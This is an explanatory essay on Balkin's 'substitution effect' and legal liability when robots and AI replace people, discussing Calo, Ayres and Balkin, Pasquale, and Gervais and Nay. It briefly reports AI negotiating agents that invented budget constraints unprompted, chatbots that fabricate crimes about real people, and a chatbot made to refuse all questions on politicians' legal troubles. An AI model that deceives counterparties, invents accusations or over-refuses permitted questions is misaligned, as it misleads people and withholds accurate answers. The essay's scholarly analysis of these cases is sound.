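# Jack Balkin's substitution effect: what changes in law when robots and AI stand in for people

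## What question about robots and law was Balkin answering?

The legal scholar Jack Balkin used the term "substitution effect" to describe people's willingness to let robots and artificial intelligence (AI) programs stand in for humans or animals, but only in certain contexts and for certain purposes. People treat such a machine as a person for one function, such as driving, fighting or consoling, and as an object otherwise. Balkin argued that this substitution hides relations of power and responsibility between people. The term is unrelated to the substitution effect in consumer economics, which concerns how buyers react to prices.

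Balkin, a professor of constitutional law at Yale, introduced the substitution effect in *The Path of Robotics Law* (2015), a short reply to Ryan Calo's *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (2015). Balkin opens his essay by asking what key problems robotics presents for law. Calo, who teaches law at the University of Washington and studies privacy and automation, was working on the same question. The background to this question was an older dispute about whether a technology can have its own body of law.

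That quarrel came out of cyberlaw, the field that legal academics built around the Internet from the mid-1990s. A website in one American state could sell to or defraud a customer in any other, so judges had to decide when the customer's state could hear a case against a seller who had never been there. In a trademark dispute over the name Zippo, a federal court in Pennsylvania held that an interactive website was enough, but one that only displayed information was not. Similar questions arose in copyright, free speech and privacy. In 1996 the judge Frank Easterbrook told an early cyberlaw conference that these questions did not make up a distinct subject. Many lawsuits involve horses, including disputes over sales, veterinary care and kicks, but he argued that a course on "the law of the horse" would be shallow and would miss the principles that unify law. Kaminski (2021), in *Technological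 "Disruption" of the Law's Imagined Scene*, says Easterbrook was wrong. She credits the legal scholar Joel Reidenberg with finding the unifying principles soon afterwards, chiefly that the design of a system sets rules for its users much as law does. Anyone who wanted a law of robots in 2015 had to answer Easterbrook's objection again.

### Calo's three qualities

Calo answered it with the idea of "essential qualities", the characteristics that set a technology apart from its predecessors and its components. The Internet's were connection, collaboration and control, and they gave rise to the main disputes of cyberlaw. Robots have different qualities, so the law of robots will have different disputes. By robots he meant artificial things that, to some degree, sense the world, process what they sense and act on the world. He set aside conscious machines as a different kind of problem.

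Embodiment, the first quality, is a robot's capacity to act physically on the world and so cause physical harm. Calo's example comes from tort law, which lets people sue for compensation for wrongs other than breach of contract. Courts protected the young software industry with a tort rule called the economic loss doctrine, which limits claims for purely financial loss. Hardly anyone would think of suing Microsoft because Word froze and lost a manuscript, for example. The doctrine does not cover physical injury, and courts have let suits proceed where faulty software hurt someone. In 1996, Congress separately protected online platforms from liability for what their users say. Calo expected Congress to find it hard to do the same for robot makers, because their products can injure people and the case for protecting them has little to do with free speech.

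Emergence is useful or harmful behaviour that nobody specifically planned or could fully predict from a system. Calo preferred the word to "autonomy", which suggests that the machine makes decisions and has intentions. The artist Darius Kazemi built a program that buys random items on Amazon. Calo imagined it buying Nazi paraphernalia in France, apparently in breach of French law. A criminal court would look for mens rea, the state of mind, such as intent or knowledge, that some legal rules require for liability. It might well find none, because the person who started the program neither chose the purchase nor knew about it.

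The third quality, social valence, is people's tendency to respond to robots as if they were living agents. Calo shows why this matters legally with two cases set at the same warehouse window. In the first, a barrel rolls out, and a court infers that the owner was careless. In the second, a man jumps out, and the court asks whether he was doing his job at the time, because under respondeat superior an employer is liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work. The law has separate rules for tools and persons, and a robot that people treat as something in between fits neither set very well.

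Calo could draw on research in psychology. In a classic 1944 experiment, people attributed social roles to simple shapes moving on a screen. More recently, the psychologist Peter Kahn and colleagues found that subjects did not consider humanlike robots alive, yet attributed mental states to them and found it hard to cause the robots discomfort. Kahn's group suggested that robots might belong to a new category of being.

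Calo drew several consequences from this, starting with how people assign blame. In research at Stanford, people who worked through a robot shared more of the blame for failure and praise for success with it when it was more humanlike. Calo guessed that after a fatal accident with a humanlike police robot, the public would not expect to see that model on patrol for some time, even though other officers carry guns the day after a police shooting. Robots also make people feel watched, so one in the home could intrude on privacy without recording anything. People can grow attached to robots as well, and a soldier in Iraq ran fifty metres under machine-gun fire to rescue a disabled one. American tort law compensates people injured while rescuing a person but not while rescuing a possession, even a pet, and Calo asked whether courts can keep to that rule when the attachment is deep and predictable.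 He also asked what a court should award someone who grieves for a destroyed robot, since no market sells a replacement for the bond. Finally, he took up researcher Kate Darling's argument that a society might want to forbid cruelty to lifelike machines because of its effect on the people who commit or watch it.

The support for these claims is uneven. Some rest on experiments, the one about soldiers rests largely on anecdote and a single 2013 study, and the one about the police robot is conjecture. Calo noted that the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman thinks the whole effect is overrated. Balkin's summary also states one finding more strongly than Calo did. Balkin writes that people blame a humanlike robot "rather than" the person using it, but Calo reported only that the person shares the blame with the robot. Much of the worry about responsibility depends on which is true, because operators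 who only share the blame still answer for what happened.

Calo ended his discussion of social valence by predicting that courts may have to recognise a new kind of legal subject "halfway between person and object". This was one of several systematic changes he expected, and he used systematic change to test whether a technology deserves separate treatment. A technology passes if its spread requires broad changes to laws or institutions to keep the existing balance of values or reach a better one. Radio passed because it led to a new federal commission, and railways passed because they helped to spread negligence as a measure of liability. Negligence is the failure to take the care that a reasonable person would take. *Taking Scale Seriously in Technology Law* (McKenna and Hartzog, 2026) cites a 1947 case for a formula that some courts use, under which omitting a precaution is negligent when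 P × L > B, where P is the probability of the harm, L is the size of the loss and B is the burden of preventing it. If a $200 repair would remove a one-in-a-hundred chance of a $50,000 injury, P × L is $500, so an owner who skips the repair is negligent.

With emergent machines, nobody may be able to foresee the harm, let alone estimate P. Calo therefore expected a larger role for strict liability, under which a defendant is liable for a harm without proof of fault. He imagined a minor criminal offence for deploying a machine that then causes a specific harm it was physically capable of causing. He expected tort law to rely less on whether the defendant could have anticipated the injury and more on managing risk, and he proposed a Federal Robotics Commission to advise courts and agencies. According to a 2014 commentary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), in most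 of the examples in Calo's draft a robot injures someone and nobody is liable.

### Balkin's objection

Balkin called Calo's account "just terrific" but rejected its first step, which was to look for the technology's essence. The title of his essay echoes *The Path of the Law*, an 1897 lecture in which Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr. argued that lawyers should understand law through its social function and practical use. Balkin wanted lawyers to approach machines the same way, by asking which features of social life a technology makes newly salient, meaning which problems it brings to the foreground. The answer will keep changing, because people find uses for a tool that its designers never foresaw, and change how they deal with one another as they do so.

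Balkin's most everyday example is the mobile phone. Around 1985, people might have said that its essential characteristic was making calls away from home. By 2015, calling was a minor use of a pocket computer, and the name "phone" was left over from its earlier use.

The Internet is a longer example. In 1991 people used it mostly for e-mail and exchanging files, and an observer would probably have listed its essential features as the ability to cross borders at will, the cheap and fast movement of information, and anonymity. By 1999 it was clear that states could control much Internet traffic and that true anonymity was rarer than people had supposed, and discussion had turned to filtering and surveillance. Less than ten years later, the most prominent feature seemed to be the low cost of organising large numbers of people to write software or report news. On this view, Calo could sum up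 the Internet as connection, collaboration and control only because he had more than two decades of hindsight, whereas robotics in 2015 was still nearer its start.

Balkin then turned to embodiment, the quality that looks most like a physical fact. Computers have always had bodies, and a laptop can break a toe if someone drops it. Calo was concerned with harm that comes from a machine's programming and its interaction with its surroundings, which can be financial or emotional as well as physical. Physical injury stands out to lawyers because judges and Congress had already limited liability for the other kinds. Without those limits, a robot that breaks an arm would look less special beside a program that empties a bank account. Kaminski, who compares the two men's positions, holds the more general view that a feature of a technology disrupts law only where existing law has made that feature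 matter.

This is also why Balkin did not separate robots from AI agents, meaning programs that act without a body. Trading algorithms can destabilise a securities market without physically touching anyone. A robotic cat can engage its elderly owner both physically and emotionally, and a smart home that sets the temperature and orders the groceries fits several categories. Even a program without a body can have social valence, because it may seem alive when it speaks, much as a robot may when it moves, and people have long associated speech with humanity more closely than motion. Nobody in 2015 knew how designers would combine these features, so a legal category that depended on moving parts might not last.

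Calo later gave a good example of the danger in *Ryan Calo Wants to Change the Relationship Between Law and Technology* (Hendrix, 2025). Nevada based a pioneering driverless-car law on the one car Google had shown it, and defined the technology by whether a computer substitutes for what a driver would do. Luxury carmakers then noticed that lane correction, adaptive cruise control and self-parking all met the definition, so their ordinary models would need special licence plates and a large bond. The state had to start over. The legislators had pictured a computer replacing the driver entirely or not at all, but a self-parking car replaces the driver for only one task.

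### How far apart they were

Balkin and Calo differ less on method than Balkin suggested. Calo, too, wrote that what matters for law is not a technology's precise architecture but "the possibilities and experiences the architecture generates and circumscribes". He pointed out that debates about the Internet concern the kind of communication that packet switching permits, not the switching of data packets. Calo also explained that physical harm matters because courts had already excused the other kinds, and Balkin used this fact against him. Calo has since moved closer to Balkin's view. Daniel Gervais, reviewing Calo's 2025 book *Law and Technology* for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, quotes him as now seeing technology as "a contingent bundle of affordances, rather than a stable construct". An affordance is something that a tool allows people to do. Calo credits the change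 to his reading in the social study of science and technology. But he has not given up essences altogether, because the first step of the book's method is still to define a technology's essential attributes, as Wu explains in *Book review* (2026).

Balkin also makes some assumptions about what robots are. He accepts the use of legal fictions, which courts treat as true for a practical purpose while knowing that they are not. For instance, a court might pretend that a robot had mens rea so that it could hold the owner liable under respondeat superior. Fossa (2018), in *Legal Fictions and the Essence of Robots*, doubts that Balkin can take this approach without a view of what robots really are. Balkin's main advice is to look past the machine to the people who deploy it. Fossa argues that this advice assumes robots are tools and not responsible agents, which is a claim about their nature, though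 he concedes that he cannot prove the assumption drives the advice. His point seems right, but its force is limited because Balkin confined the assumption to "this early point in history", which makes it a provisional judgment about present machines rather than a claim about the essence of robots.

Balkin and Calo disagree most about the plain replacement of people. Calo imagined a large fast-food chain automating one or more jobs, which would move so much spending from wages to equipment that most American states would have to re-examine their tax laws. He nonetheless called the change "superficial", and compared it to updating the rules on texting at the wheel once cars drive themselves, or to the old statutes that still require a seat for the lift operator. This seems inconsistent with his own test, which treats a technology as exceptional if it requires systemic legal change, because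 he also granted that the law would need deep or systemic changes here. He seems uninterested in the fast-food machine because it only repeats what a worker did and shows no emergence.

McKenna and Hartzog quote the passage, without criticising it, as an example of legal writing about scale, and their article offers a way to test it. They distinguish cases where more of an activity brings more of the same effects from cases where it brings effects of a new kind. For example, a few delivery robots on a pavement are a nuisance, but enough of them change the character of a walkable neighbourhood. The effects themselves must differ for a case to fall in the second category; a different legal response is not enough. By that standard, the tax problem alone may well be more of the same, and Calo's adjective could be defended. It is harder to defend if we also consider what happens between people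 when the worker is gone.

Balkin thought that all of Calo's examples of social valence were cases of people substituting a machine for a living thing. He added cases that Calo had left out of that discussion, in which a company or a government does this deliberately. A company that replaces its staff with machines no longer has to deal with a union, which changes the balance of power between employer and workers even if every machine does exactly what its makers predicted.

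## What is the substitution effect, and how does it work?

People usually know that a robot is not alive, even when they are training a robotic dog to do tricks or are patients stroking a robotic seal. Balkin thought the problem for law came from their willingness to let the machine stand in for a living thing anyway, rather than from confusion about what it is. Robohub's *American law needs a reboot when it comes to robots* (2016) credits the Stanford researcher Clifford Nass with a similar idea from 1996, that people treat computers as social actors even when they know better.

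Balkin treated the projection of feelings onto objects as a special case of substitution. People have always projected feelings this way, hearing the wind howl and thinking their ships loyal. But a person can put a machine in someone's place without feeling anything towards it, as when an employer buys a robot to pack boxes. Substitution is therefore a wider idea than Calo's social valence, which covers only how people respond to the machine.

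Balkin chose the word "substitution" because a substitute is rarely the full equal of what it replaces. A substitute teacher can teach fractions to a fourth-grade class for less pay, but the children may respect the substitute less than their regular teacher, and the school probably offers no pension. Margarine gives people the satisfaction of butter with fewer calories, but they do not mistake it for butter, whatever the manufacturer tells them. In both cases, people accept the equivalence provisionally because it benefits them and, as Balkin puts it, "often reserve the right to reject the asserted identity when it suits them".

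### Four marks of a substitute's status

Calo had written about a legal subject halfway between person and object. Balkin explained "halfway" by saying that the status people give a machine may be incomplete, contextual, unstable and, above all, opportunistic. He did not define the four words separately, but his examples make each one fairly clear.

The status is incomplete because the machine receives only part of a person's standing, much as a substitute teacher runs the classroom but doesn't receive a pension. It is contextual because the same robot can be treated differently in different settings. A patient may blame a surgical robot for a failed operation, while the hospital's accountants treat it as depreciating equipment. The status is also unstable because people can take it back, as when soldiers who held a funeral for one bomb-disposal robot strip the next for parts.

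Opportunism means that people give a machine whichever status benefits them. Balkin expected owners to claim the credit, and the legal protection, for whatever good their machines produce, and to deny responsibility when the machines destroy property, make threats or defame someone. Owners will play down emergence when they claim credit and stress it when they deny responsibility. For example, a publisher might claim the copyright in a novel that its program wrote, then protest that nobody could have predicted the text when a character turns out to libel a real person. Balkin understandably put "above all" before this mark, because a status that varies with the owner's interests is worse than an inconsistent one if it leaves other people to pay for the harm.

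### Emotional and deliberate substitution

Balkin calls some substitution "innocent, emotional, almost instinctual". A soldier who mourns a bomb-disposal robot, for example, credits it with comradeship, courage and commitment to the unit, and a patient who blames a surgical robot treats it as human enough to be at fault.

Sometimes people substitute machines for humans deliberately. A government may send robots to fight because robots have no families and do not come home in body bags, so losing them is less likely to weaken political support for a war. A company may prefer machines to workers because machines take no coffee breaks and have no drinking or emotional problems. Balkin compared such decisions to choosing a nondairy creamer, because the people making them hope to get all the benefits of a human with none of the drawbacks.

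He nonetheless called the two kinds "two sides of a coin". He argues that a substitute either serves in place of another, as a substitute teacher does, or is something we use in place of another, as a cook uses margarine. Both service and use occur whether the need is emotional or practical. A companion robot serves its owner's wish for company, and the owner uses it to satisfy that wish. Balkin cites Hegel's account of master and slave, in which the master's position turns into its opposite, and suggests that people may come to depend on machines for comfort or for tasks they can no longer do themselves.

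The bomb-disposal robot illustrates the connection more convincingly than this play on words. An army deploys it to spare human lives, and the soldiers who work beside it then grow attached to it. A manufacturer can also give a device a friendly face so that customers' instinctive attachment serves the company's purpose. The industrial examples fit less well. A factory owner may treat a packing machine purely as equipment, and in no respect as a person, although it does a person's job. Balkin's 2015 definition, in which people make something stand in for a human and "treat the entity as such", hardly covers that owner.

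Courts and legislatures can also substitute deliberately, through legal fictions. Under American copyright law, an employer counts as the author of a work that an employee makes on the job, which the law calls a "work made for hire". If a court treated a program's picture as a work made for hire, somebody could own the picture with little change to existing law. Like other substitutions, this one would be partial, because the program would take the employee's place only for that purpose and would not be paid wages. Balkin defended this fiction, like the fiction that a robot had mens rea, as a way to keep the law working when machines behave unpredictably, in some cases only until lawmakers pass more thorough reforms.

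### Moving one capacity into a machine

An employer who hires a human carer gets a whole person, who cares for patients but also gets tired, has a family, wants a raise and may object to how the home is run. Designers of a robot carer can try to reproduce only the caring. Balkin lists capacities that people might separate in this way, including labouring, fighting, nurturing, creating, consoling, entertaining and giving sexual satisfaction. A machine built around one of these capacities is a special-purpose human being, and its owner can put copies of it wherever that capacity is wanted.

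A partial substitute for a person is sometimes inferior, but Balkin argued that it can also be better because it is partial. A robot carer does not tire of a patient's demands, and a robot soldier does not suffer from post-traumatic stress disorder, because neither is fully human. This explanation does not fit all of his examples. A trading program outperforms a floor trader mainly because it is faster, which has little to do with the human traits it lacks.

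The argument is stronger for care and combat. The traits that a designer leaves out are drawbacks for whoever deploys the machine, but some of them protect other people. Public grief over dead soldiers can restrain a government that is considering a war, and workers who can organise restrain their employer. A robot that suits a general better than a soldier does may, for the same reason, be worse for citizens who want fewer wars.

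### The companion robot that reports to its maker

In 2015, Balkin wrote only one sentence about companion robots. He said that when such a robot sends personal data to a corporation, its owner feels betrayed, although nobody would think that a camera and a microphone could betray them. Balkin (2018) supplied most of the details in *Free Speech in the Algorithmic Society*, using Amazon's voice assistant Alexa as the robot and the English valet as the human it replaces.

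The designers of home robots have isolated one human capacity, attentive personal service. Jeeves, the valet in P. G. Wodehouse's stories, sees every foolish thing his employer Bertie Wooster does and repeatedly gets him out of trouble. Wooster also relies on him not to tell anyone. A home robot is similarly attentive, since it needs to record and remember its owner's requests to serve them. But its designers can reproduce the valet's attentiveness without making the robot keep what it learns private.

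Both the owner and the manufacturer deploy the robot. The owner puts it on the kitchen table, and the manufacturer runs the software and stores what the device hears on company servers. Balkin writes of a person talking to Alexa, "You are speaking to a corporation." The owner gains convenience and perhaps companionship, while the corporation gains an intimate record of life in the home, which it can combine with data about many other people. Other businesses may also gain if they receive the profiles that smart devices build of their users, which they can use to decide what to offer them.

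The company can stop treating the robot as equivalent to a person at any time. It may advertise a helper or a friend, but when the data leave the house, it can treat the device as an ordinary connected product, covered by terms of service the customer has accepted. The owner is slower to change, perhaps doing so only when putting the robot in a cupboard without the notice a valet would expect. An owner who feels betrayed on learning about the data is still treating the robot as a person, because only someone we trust can betray us. The owner has good reason to be angry, but with the company rather than the robot, because the company decided what the robot would send. Balkin had this in mind when he wrote that substitutes for people further obscure the relations between human beings.

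Balkin thought this would change consumer protection as a whole. In his view, the typical problem shifts from a Coke bottle that explodes in the customer's face in the twentieth century to one that spies on the customer in the twenty-first.

### How courts had already handled substitutes

American judges were deciding when a machine counts as a person long before Balkin wrote. In *Robots in American Law*, Calo (2016) drew nine case studies from half a century of cases involving robots. According to the University of Miami School of Law's *Ryan Calo on ‘Robots In American Law’*, he did this partly to test scholars' claims about robots and law against disputes that courts had already settled. He concluded that robots blur the line between people and instruments, which is close to Balkin's description of machines that straddle "persons and instruments".

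One dispute arose because Maryland taxed food differently at places that put on a performance. In *Comptroller of Treasury v. Family Entertainment Centers of Essex, Inc* (Judge Weant, 1987), the state's Comptroller demanded unpaid admissions and amusement tax from the companies that owned three Chuck E. Cheese restaurants, where life-size mechanical puppets danced and sang. The court decided that the puppets did not perform. In a passage that Vice quotes, it reasoned that a pre-programmed robot can do a menial task but has no skill, and so leaves no room for "spontaneous human flaw". It compared the band to an "embellished jukebox", Atlas Obscura reports. The restaurants benefited because the puppets took the place of musicians for diners without bringing the tax that a live band presumably would have.

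In a dispute over the wreck of the steamship *Central America*, an underwater robot counted as a substitute for human divers in taking possession. The ship had lain nearly a mile and a half down in the Atlantic for about 130 years, and several teams were looking for it. Under maritime law, the first salvor to take possession of a wreck can exclude the others and claim a large share of its value. Salvors usually took possession by sending divers, but the Columbus-America Discovery Group was unable or unwilling to send anyone so deep, so it sent the robot instead.

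The court accepted this and devised a test for what it called "telepossession". According to Robohub, the salvor must find the wreck, have live images of it, place a robot nearby that can manipulate objects there, and intend to exercise control. Columbus-America met the test, and the court barred its competitors. The Strauss Center at the University of Texas, which hosted a talk by Calo, said courts still used the test at the time of the talk. The case shows that a substitution can be partial, since the robot stood in for a diver's eyes and hands but the intention still had to come from the salvors.

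Calo thought that judges had reached questionable or contradictory results because they misunderstood robots. He found that they tend to picture a robot as a thing that does only what someone directs it to do, which is no longer true. He may well be right about how judges picture robots, but the two outcomes need not contradict each other. A tax on performances and a rule about possession serve different purposes, so a machine can reasonably replace a person under one and not the other. On Balkin's account, we should expect this kind of variation.

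In a third case, Samsung used a robot version of the game-show hostess Vanna White in an advertisement, and she sued under the right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their identity. Calo recounts in *What the Past of Robotics Law Says About Its Future* that the majority of a federal appeals court thought in 1993 that the robot represented her, but a dissenting judge objected that nobody could reasonably confuse the two. The judge was surely right about that, but a substitute in Balkin's sense does not need to fool anyone. The robot could take White's place in the advertisement because viewers knew whom it stood for.

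These cases illustrate the idea but don't show how often it matters. Calo selected them from hundreds, and in many of the others the robot was incidental. When a robotic lawnmower injured a cameraman on a film set, for example, the legal issue was basically the same as if a stage light had fallen on him.

### From a habit to its effects on power

Balkin widened the term in "The Three Laws of Robotics in the Age of Big Data", a lecture he gave at Ohio State University in October 2016 that the university's law journal published in 2017. Its abstract defines the substitution effect as the "multiple effects on social power and social relations" that arise when robots, AI agents and algorithms substitute for human beings. The term now referred to the consequences of substitution rather than to something people do, as it had in 2015. The new definition also added algorithms to the list of substitutes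 and no longer mentioned animals.

The new definition covers the factory owner who sees a packing machine as mere equipment, because the machine still changes the owner's relations with the workers. It also covers a bank that replaces its loan officers with a scoring program, even if no applicant sees the program or feels anything about it. The disadvantage is that almost any automation that shifts power between people could qualify, so the term no longer refers to one pattern of behaviour.

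Balkin paired the wider definition with a warning about the homunculus fallacy, the false belief that a little person with good or bad intentions sits inside a robot or program. The warning is consistent with his earlier view that people do not usually confuse robots with living things, because a rejected applicant can know that a bank's program is not alive and still ask whether it is prejudiced, as if it had an opinion of its customers. That question draws attention away from the bank, which chose the program and decided how to use its scores. A court that pretends an algorithm had mens rea does not commit the fallacy, because it knows that it is pretending, but people who read about the judgment in a newspaper might take it literally.

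The lecture's title refers to the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov, who imagined three laws programmed into every robot. Balkin thought the laws of robotics should instead bind the people and organisations that use robots. He said in the lecture, and repeated in 2018, that "the problem is not the robots; it is the humans." Governments and businesses can now use algorithms to monitor and make decisions about large numbers of people, who know much less about these organisations than the organisations know about them.

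Balkin's first law makes the operators of robots and algorithms "information fiduciaries" towards their users and customers. A fiduciary, such as a doctor or lawyer, must act in good faith for a client who has to trust them and cannot easily check their work. Balkin thinks many digital companies are in a similar position. They must not act like con artists, who win people's trust to obtain information and then use it against them. He would give these companies fewer duties than doctors, partly because many of them fund their services by making money from personal data. The law would require the maker of the companion robot to show some of the valet's discretion.

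The other two laws protect people who have no such relationship with the company. Under the second, businesses that are not information fiduciaries still have duties to the public, and under the third, the most important of these is not to create an "algorithmic nuisance", which Balkin compares to pollution. An employer with few jobs to fill may reasonably use a program that rejects many suitable applicants but rarely accepts an unsuitable one. But programs judge people far more cheaply than staff can, so firms make more judgments, and they also buy and reuse one another's. An applicant whom one program marks as a risk may then have trouble getting a loan or a flat, even if no firm was careless. Balkin wants firms to bear the costs of the harm they do to others in this way.

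Frank Pasquale, another legal scholar, replied by proposing a fourth law to make the other three viable. In the title of his reply, which appears with the abstract in *Turing and a Fourth Law of Robotics* (2017), he calls for "preserving attribution, responsibility, and explainability".

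## Who should be liable when AI does a person's job and causes harm?

Pasquale was concerned about attribution because it can be hard to tell which person is responsible for what a machine does. Balkin had explained why in 2015. If a driverless car injures a cyclist, the possible defendants include its owner, operator and retailer, the designers of its hardware and operating system, and the programmers. Existing law can deal with someone who programs a robot to hurt people. But Balkin expected that in most cases it would be hard to show that anyone had intended the harm or known it would happen.

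The cyclist could claim negligence instead, but negligence usually requires that the defendant could have foreseen the harm. Anyone who sells driverless cars can foresee that one will eventually hit somebody, but the company that wrote the braking software may be unable to foresee that its code will fail after a particular map update on a wet evening. Strict liability is the traditional solution, but Balkin worried that it might stifle innovation in a young industry and be unsuitable for criminal law.

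It may also be hard to find out who caused the failure. Calo had emphasised that complex algorithms are unpredictable, especially when they learn from experience. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig had written that "code is law", meaning that software can control people's behaviour much as law does. Balkin replied that when software learns for itself, "code is lawless". He added that many people build these systems in layers, from the hardware up to third-party apps and plug-ins, and keep changing them after the sale. A bug may appear only when several people's work is combined. A connected car might also download updates without its owner's knowledge and take in data from other cars, and every connection gives hackers another way in.

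Defendants can exploit this uncertainty by blaming a system's emergent behavior. Balkin expected owners to take credit for their systems' successes and disown the failures. For example, a search company might claim that its rankings are its own constitutionally protected speech, then blame the algorithm when an automatic suggestion defames someone. Balkin thought the law should expect such opportunism and settle who gets the benefits as well as who pays for the injuries.

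### Risky agents without intentions

Balkin later worked out an answer with Ian Ayres in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024). They start from the fact that many legal rules depend on what a defendant intended. American copyright law, for instance, allows damages of up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement. Present AI programs do not have intentions in the way humans do, so they cannot infringe wilfully. A company might therefore escape liability by giving a program a job that an employee used to do.

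Courts already have two ways to judge people whose intentions they cannot observe, and organizations such as corporations that have no single mind. They can ascribe an intention, for example by treating someone who knew that an injury was substantially certain as if they had wanted it. They can also apply an objective standard, which compares conduct with what a reasonable person would do, whatever the actor intended. A driver who sincerely believed that 60 miles an hour was safe in fog is negligent if a reasonable driver would have slowed down.

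Ayres and Balkin would use both methods for AI. Courts would presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, a legal fiction of the kind Balkin defended in 2015. Where a rule requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a human, it would instead require the people who design, maintain and deploy the program to act reasonably. Where the law already demands more than that, as it does of fiduciaries, the higher standard would still apply.

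An AI program is never liable for the harm it causes. Ayres and Balkin compare it to an agent who acts for someone else, whom the law calls the principal. People could be liable for what a program does on their behalf, for training or supervising it carelessly, or for offering it to others when they should know it may cause harm.

The essay's general principle is that nobody should obtain "a reduced duty of care" by replacing a human agent with an AI. If a company's program makes a contract, the company cannot object that it did not know what the program was doing. A firm that uses AI to do a fiduciary's work owes its clients the highest standard of care, as a human fiduciary would. The essay does not use the term "substitution effect", but the principle addresses the same worry. Owners may benefit from a machine that doesn't tire or need breaks, but they should not face less liability because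 it lacks a guilty mind.

In some cases the proposal would impose a stricter duty on a company using AI than on a person. Under American law, a person who defames a public figure is liable only if they acted with "actual malice", meaning they knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A company whose chatbot made the same statement could be liable for careless design alone. Ayres and Balkin defend the difference by arguing that courts protect some false speech because fear of lawsuits would otherwise keep people from saying valuable things, and a program doesn't fear lawsuits.

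The company that runs the program may well fear liability. It could make its chatbot refuse every question about a politician's legal troubles, and users would then lose accurate answers along with false ones. Ayres and Balkin consider listeners' rights, but reply that the law does not excuse a malicious falsehood just because people want to hear it. This is true, but it does not address the accurate answers that an overcautious filter would block.

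### A chatbot that invents crimes

Ayres and Balkin apply their approach to a case in which a person asks a chatbot to list all the crimes that someone else has committed, and it lists crimes that never happened, with dates. They compare the chatbot to a defectively designed product. They think it makes no sense to ask whether the chatbot acted with malice, and they reject a comparison with a careless journalist because we expect journalists to investigate their sources, whereas a language model predicts text.

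The designers would have to choose training material with reasonable care, filter out potentially harmful output, test the system and update it as new problems appear. They would also have to warn users when the risk of defamation is high, though a warning would not excuse poor design. They could not blame a user who set out to defame someone, because a reasonable designer would expect some people to try. One company may train the basic model, another adapt it and a third offer it to the public, and each would owe a duty that depends on its role. This is a sensible response to the problem of many hands, but the essay does not explain how a court should divide the damages if all three were a little careless.

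The person who typed the question does have intentions, so ordinary defamation law applies if that person publishes the list. Someone who designs a prompt to produce damaging material about a public figure, true or not, acts with actual malice. Someone who asks innocently should still know that chatbots invent things, and must take reasonable steps to check the list before posting it. Ayres and Balkin expect this duty to relax if some models become reliable enough for users to reasonably trust them.

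Liability for negligence alone would leave a gap. Suppose a well-designed chatbot makes a rare mistake and falsely accuses someone of a crime, and a user reasonably believes the accusation and repeats it. Neither the designer nor the user has been negligent, so the person accused may get no compensation. Strict liability would close the gap, and Pasquale has proposed it for some machines that take over a professional's work.

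### Assisting a doctor or replacing one

Pasquale (2024), in *The Price of Autonomy*, distinguishes AI that assists medical professionals from AI that replaces them. One of his examples is software for ordering prescriptions. If the software only warns a doctor that two pills may interact badly, it assists the doctor. A patient harmed by a mistaken warning could sue both the doctor and the software company, but would have to prove that the company was negligent. If the software instead prevents the doctor from prescribing the pills together, and a patient who needed both is harmed, Pasquale would make the company strictly liable, along with others who distributed the product, because the doctor could not override the software.

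Balkin gives another reason for strict liability, which concerns patients who are poorly represented in the training data. A diagnostic program might outperform doctors on average but repeatedly miss an illness in a minority group. Under a negligence rule, its maker could cite the average and argue that it had met the standard of care. Strict liability would make the maker pay for the preventable errors, giving it a reason to look for better data.

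Pasquale therefore goes further than Ayres and Balkin. They would generally hold a machine's owner to the duty that applied to the human it replaced, and a human doctor would usually have been liable only for negligence. Pasquale intends the extra liability, because he wants technology to help professionals, not displace them. By contrast, the legal scholar Ryan Abbott argues that a supplier who can show that its machine is safer than a reasonable person should be liable only for negligence, because otherwise the law may discourage people from using the safer option.

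Pasquale replies that medicine differs from driving. A driver mostly needs to reach a destination quickly and safely, whereas a patient may need to decide whether to risk an experimental knee operation for a better chance of running again. He also thinks medical technology will need expert guidance for a long time. He would soften strict liability by limiting damages, and by using public money to pay or insure them when a machine's record is clearly at least as good as the existing standard of care. He accepts that it may still be too harsh where doctors are scarce. With these concessions, the proposal seems reasonable for software that nobody can override. It is harder to apply where a doctor can override the software but almost never does.

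Pasquale's law on attribution applies much more widely. *The New Laws of Robotics*, an excerpt from his 2020 book, would require AI systems to "always indicate the identity of their creator(s), controller(s), and owner(s)". The original creator would also have to build in constraints that record what later influences the machine and prevent bad outcomes. Anyone who hacked or disabled these constraints would become responsible for the wrongs that followed. The injured cyclist would at least have a list of names and a record of changes, though a court would still have to decide how much each party should pay.

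### Treating a program's conduct as intentional

In their 2026 article *The Phantom Agent*, Daniel Gervais and John Nay place Ayres and Balkin among writers who think that AI cannot have intentions because it has no mental states, and that responsibility must always be traced to a human. They call this position "metaphysical denial". The criticism seems overstated, because Ayres and Balkin also want courts to ascribe intentions to programs, as Gervais and Nay note a page later.

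Gervais and Nay argue that intent in law has never depended only on what someone was thinking. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a 1954 case, a man who had agreed in writing to sell his farm later said he had been joking. The court held him to the sale because his words and conduct had looked serious. Courts also convict corporations of crimes, although corporations have no minds. Gervais and Nay conclude that courts may treat what an AI does as intentional when this serves the purpose of a particular legal rule.

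Gervais and Nay support the argument with two experiments. In one, an AI agent tried to set up a server while the researchers introduced obstacles such as missing files. Across fifty trials, it never switched to a different goal. In the other, pairs of agents given only general aims, such as keeping costs down, negotiated a software licence one hundred times. They regularly invented budget limits and cost constraints. An employer is generally bound by a human negotiator's misrepresentations within the scope of the job, and Gervais and Nay would apply the same rule to AI. The negotiation experiment helps their case more because nobody told the agents to lie, whereas people chose the goal that the agent kept pursuing in the server experiment.

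They list five factors for courts to weigh:

- how far the system acts on its own initiative
- how persistently it pursues a goal
- whether its design leads people to rely on it
- how difficult its behaviour is to explain
- how risky the setting is, as in healthcare or services for children

The same conduct might count as intentional in tort but not in criminal law. The AI would not become a legal person, and responsibility would stay with the people behind it. Gervais and Nay warn that if the law gives AI behaviour no legal significance, each person involved "can point to the system's autonomy as an excuse". Their warning is close to Balkin's prediction of opportunism, although they do not attribute it to him.

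The label matters because intentional wrongs can bring broader liability, fewer defences and punitive damages. A firm whose negotiating program lied might face all three even if nobody at the firm wanted it to. But Gervais and Nay do not say how much weight each factor should carry, so firms would struggle to predict the result. Once such lies are foreseeable, Ayres and Balkin's presumption would often produce the same result with a simpler test.

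### Do defendants disown their machines?

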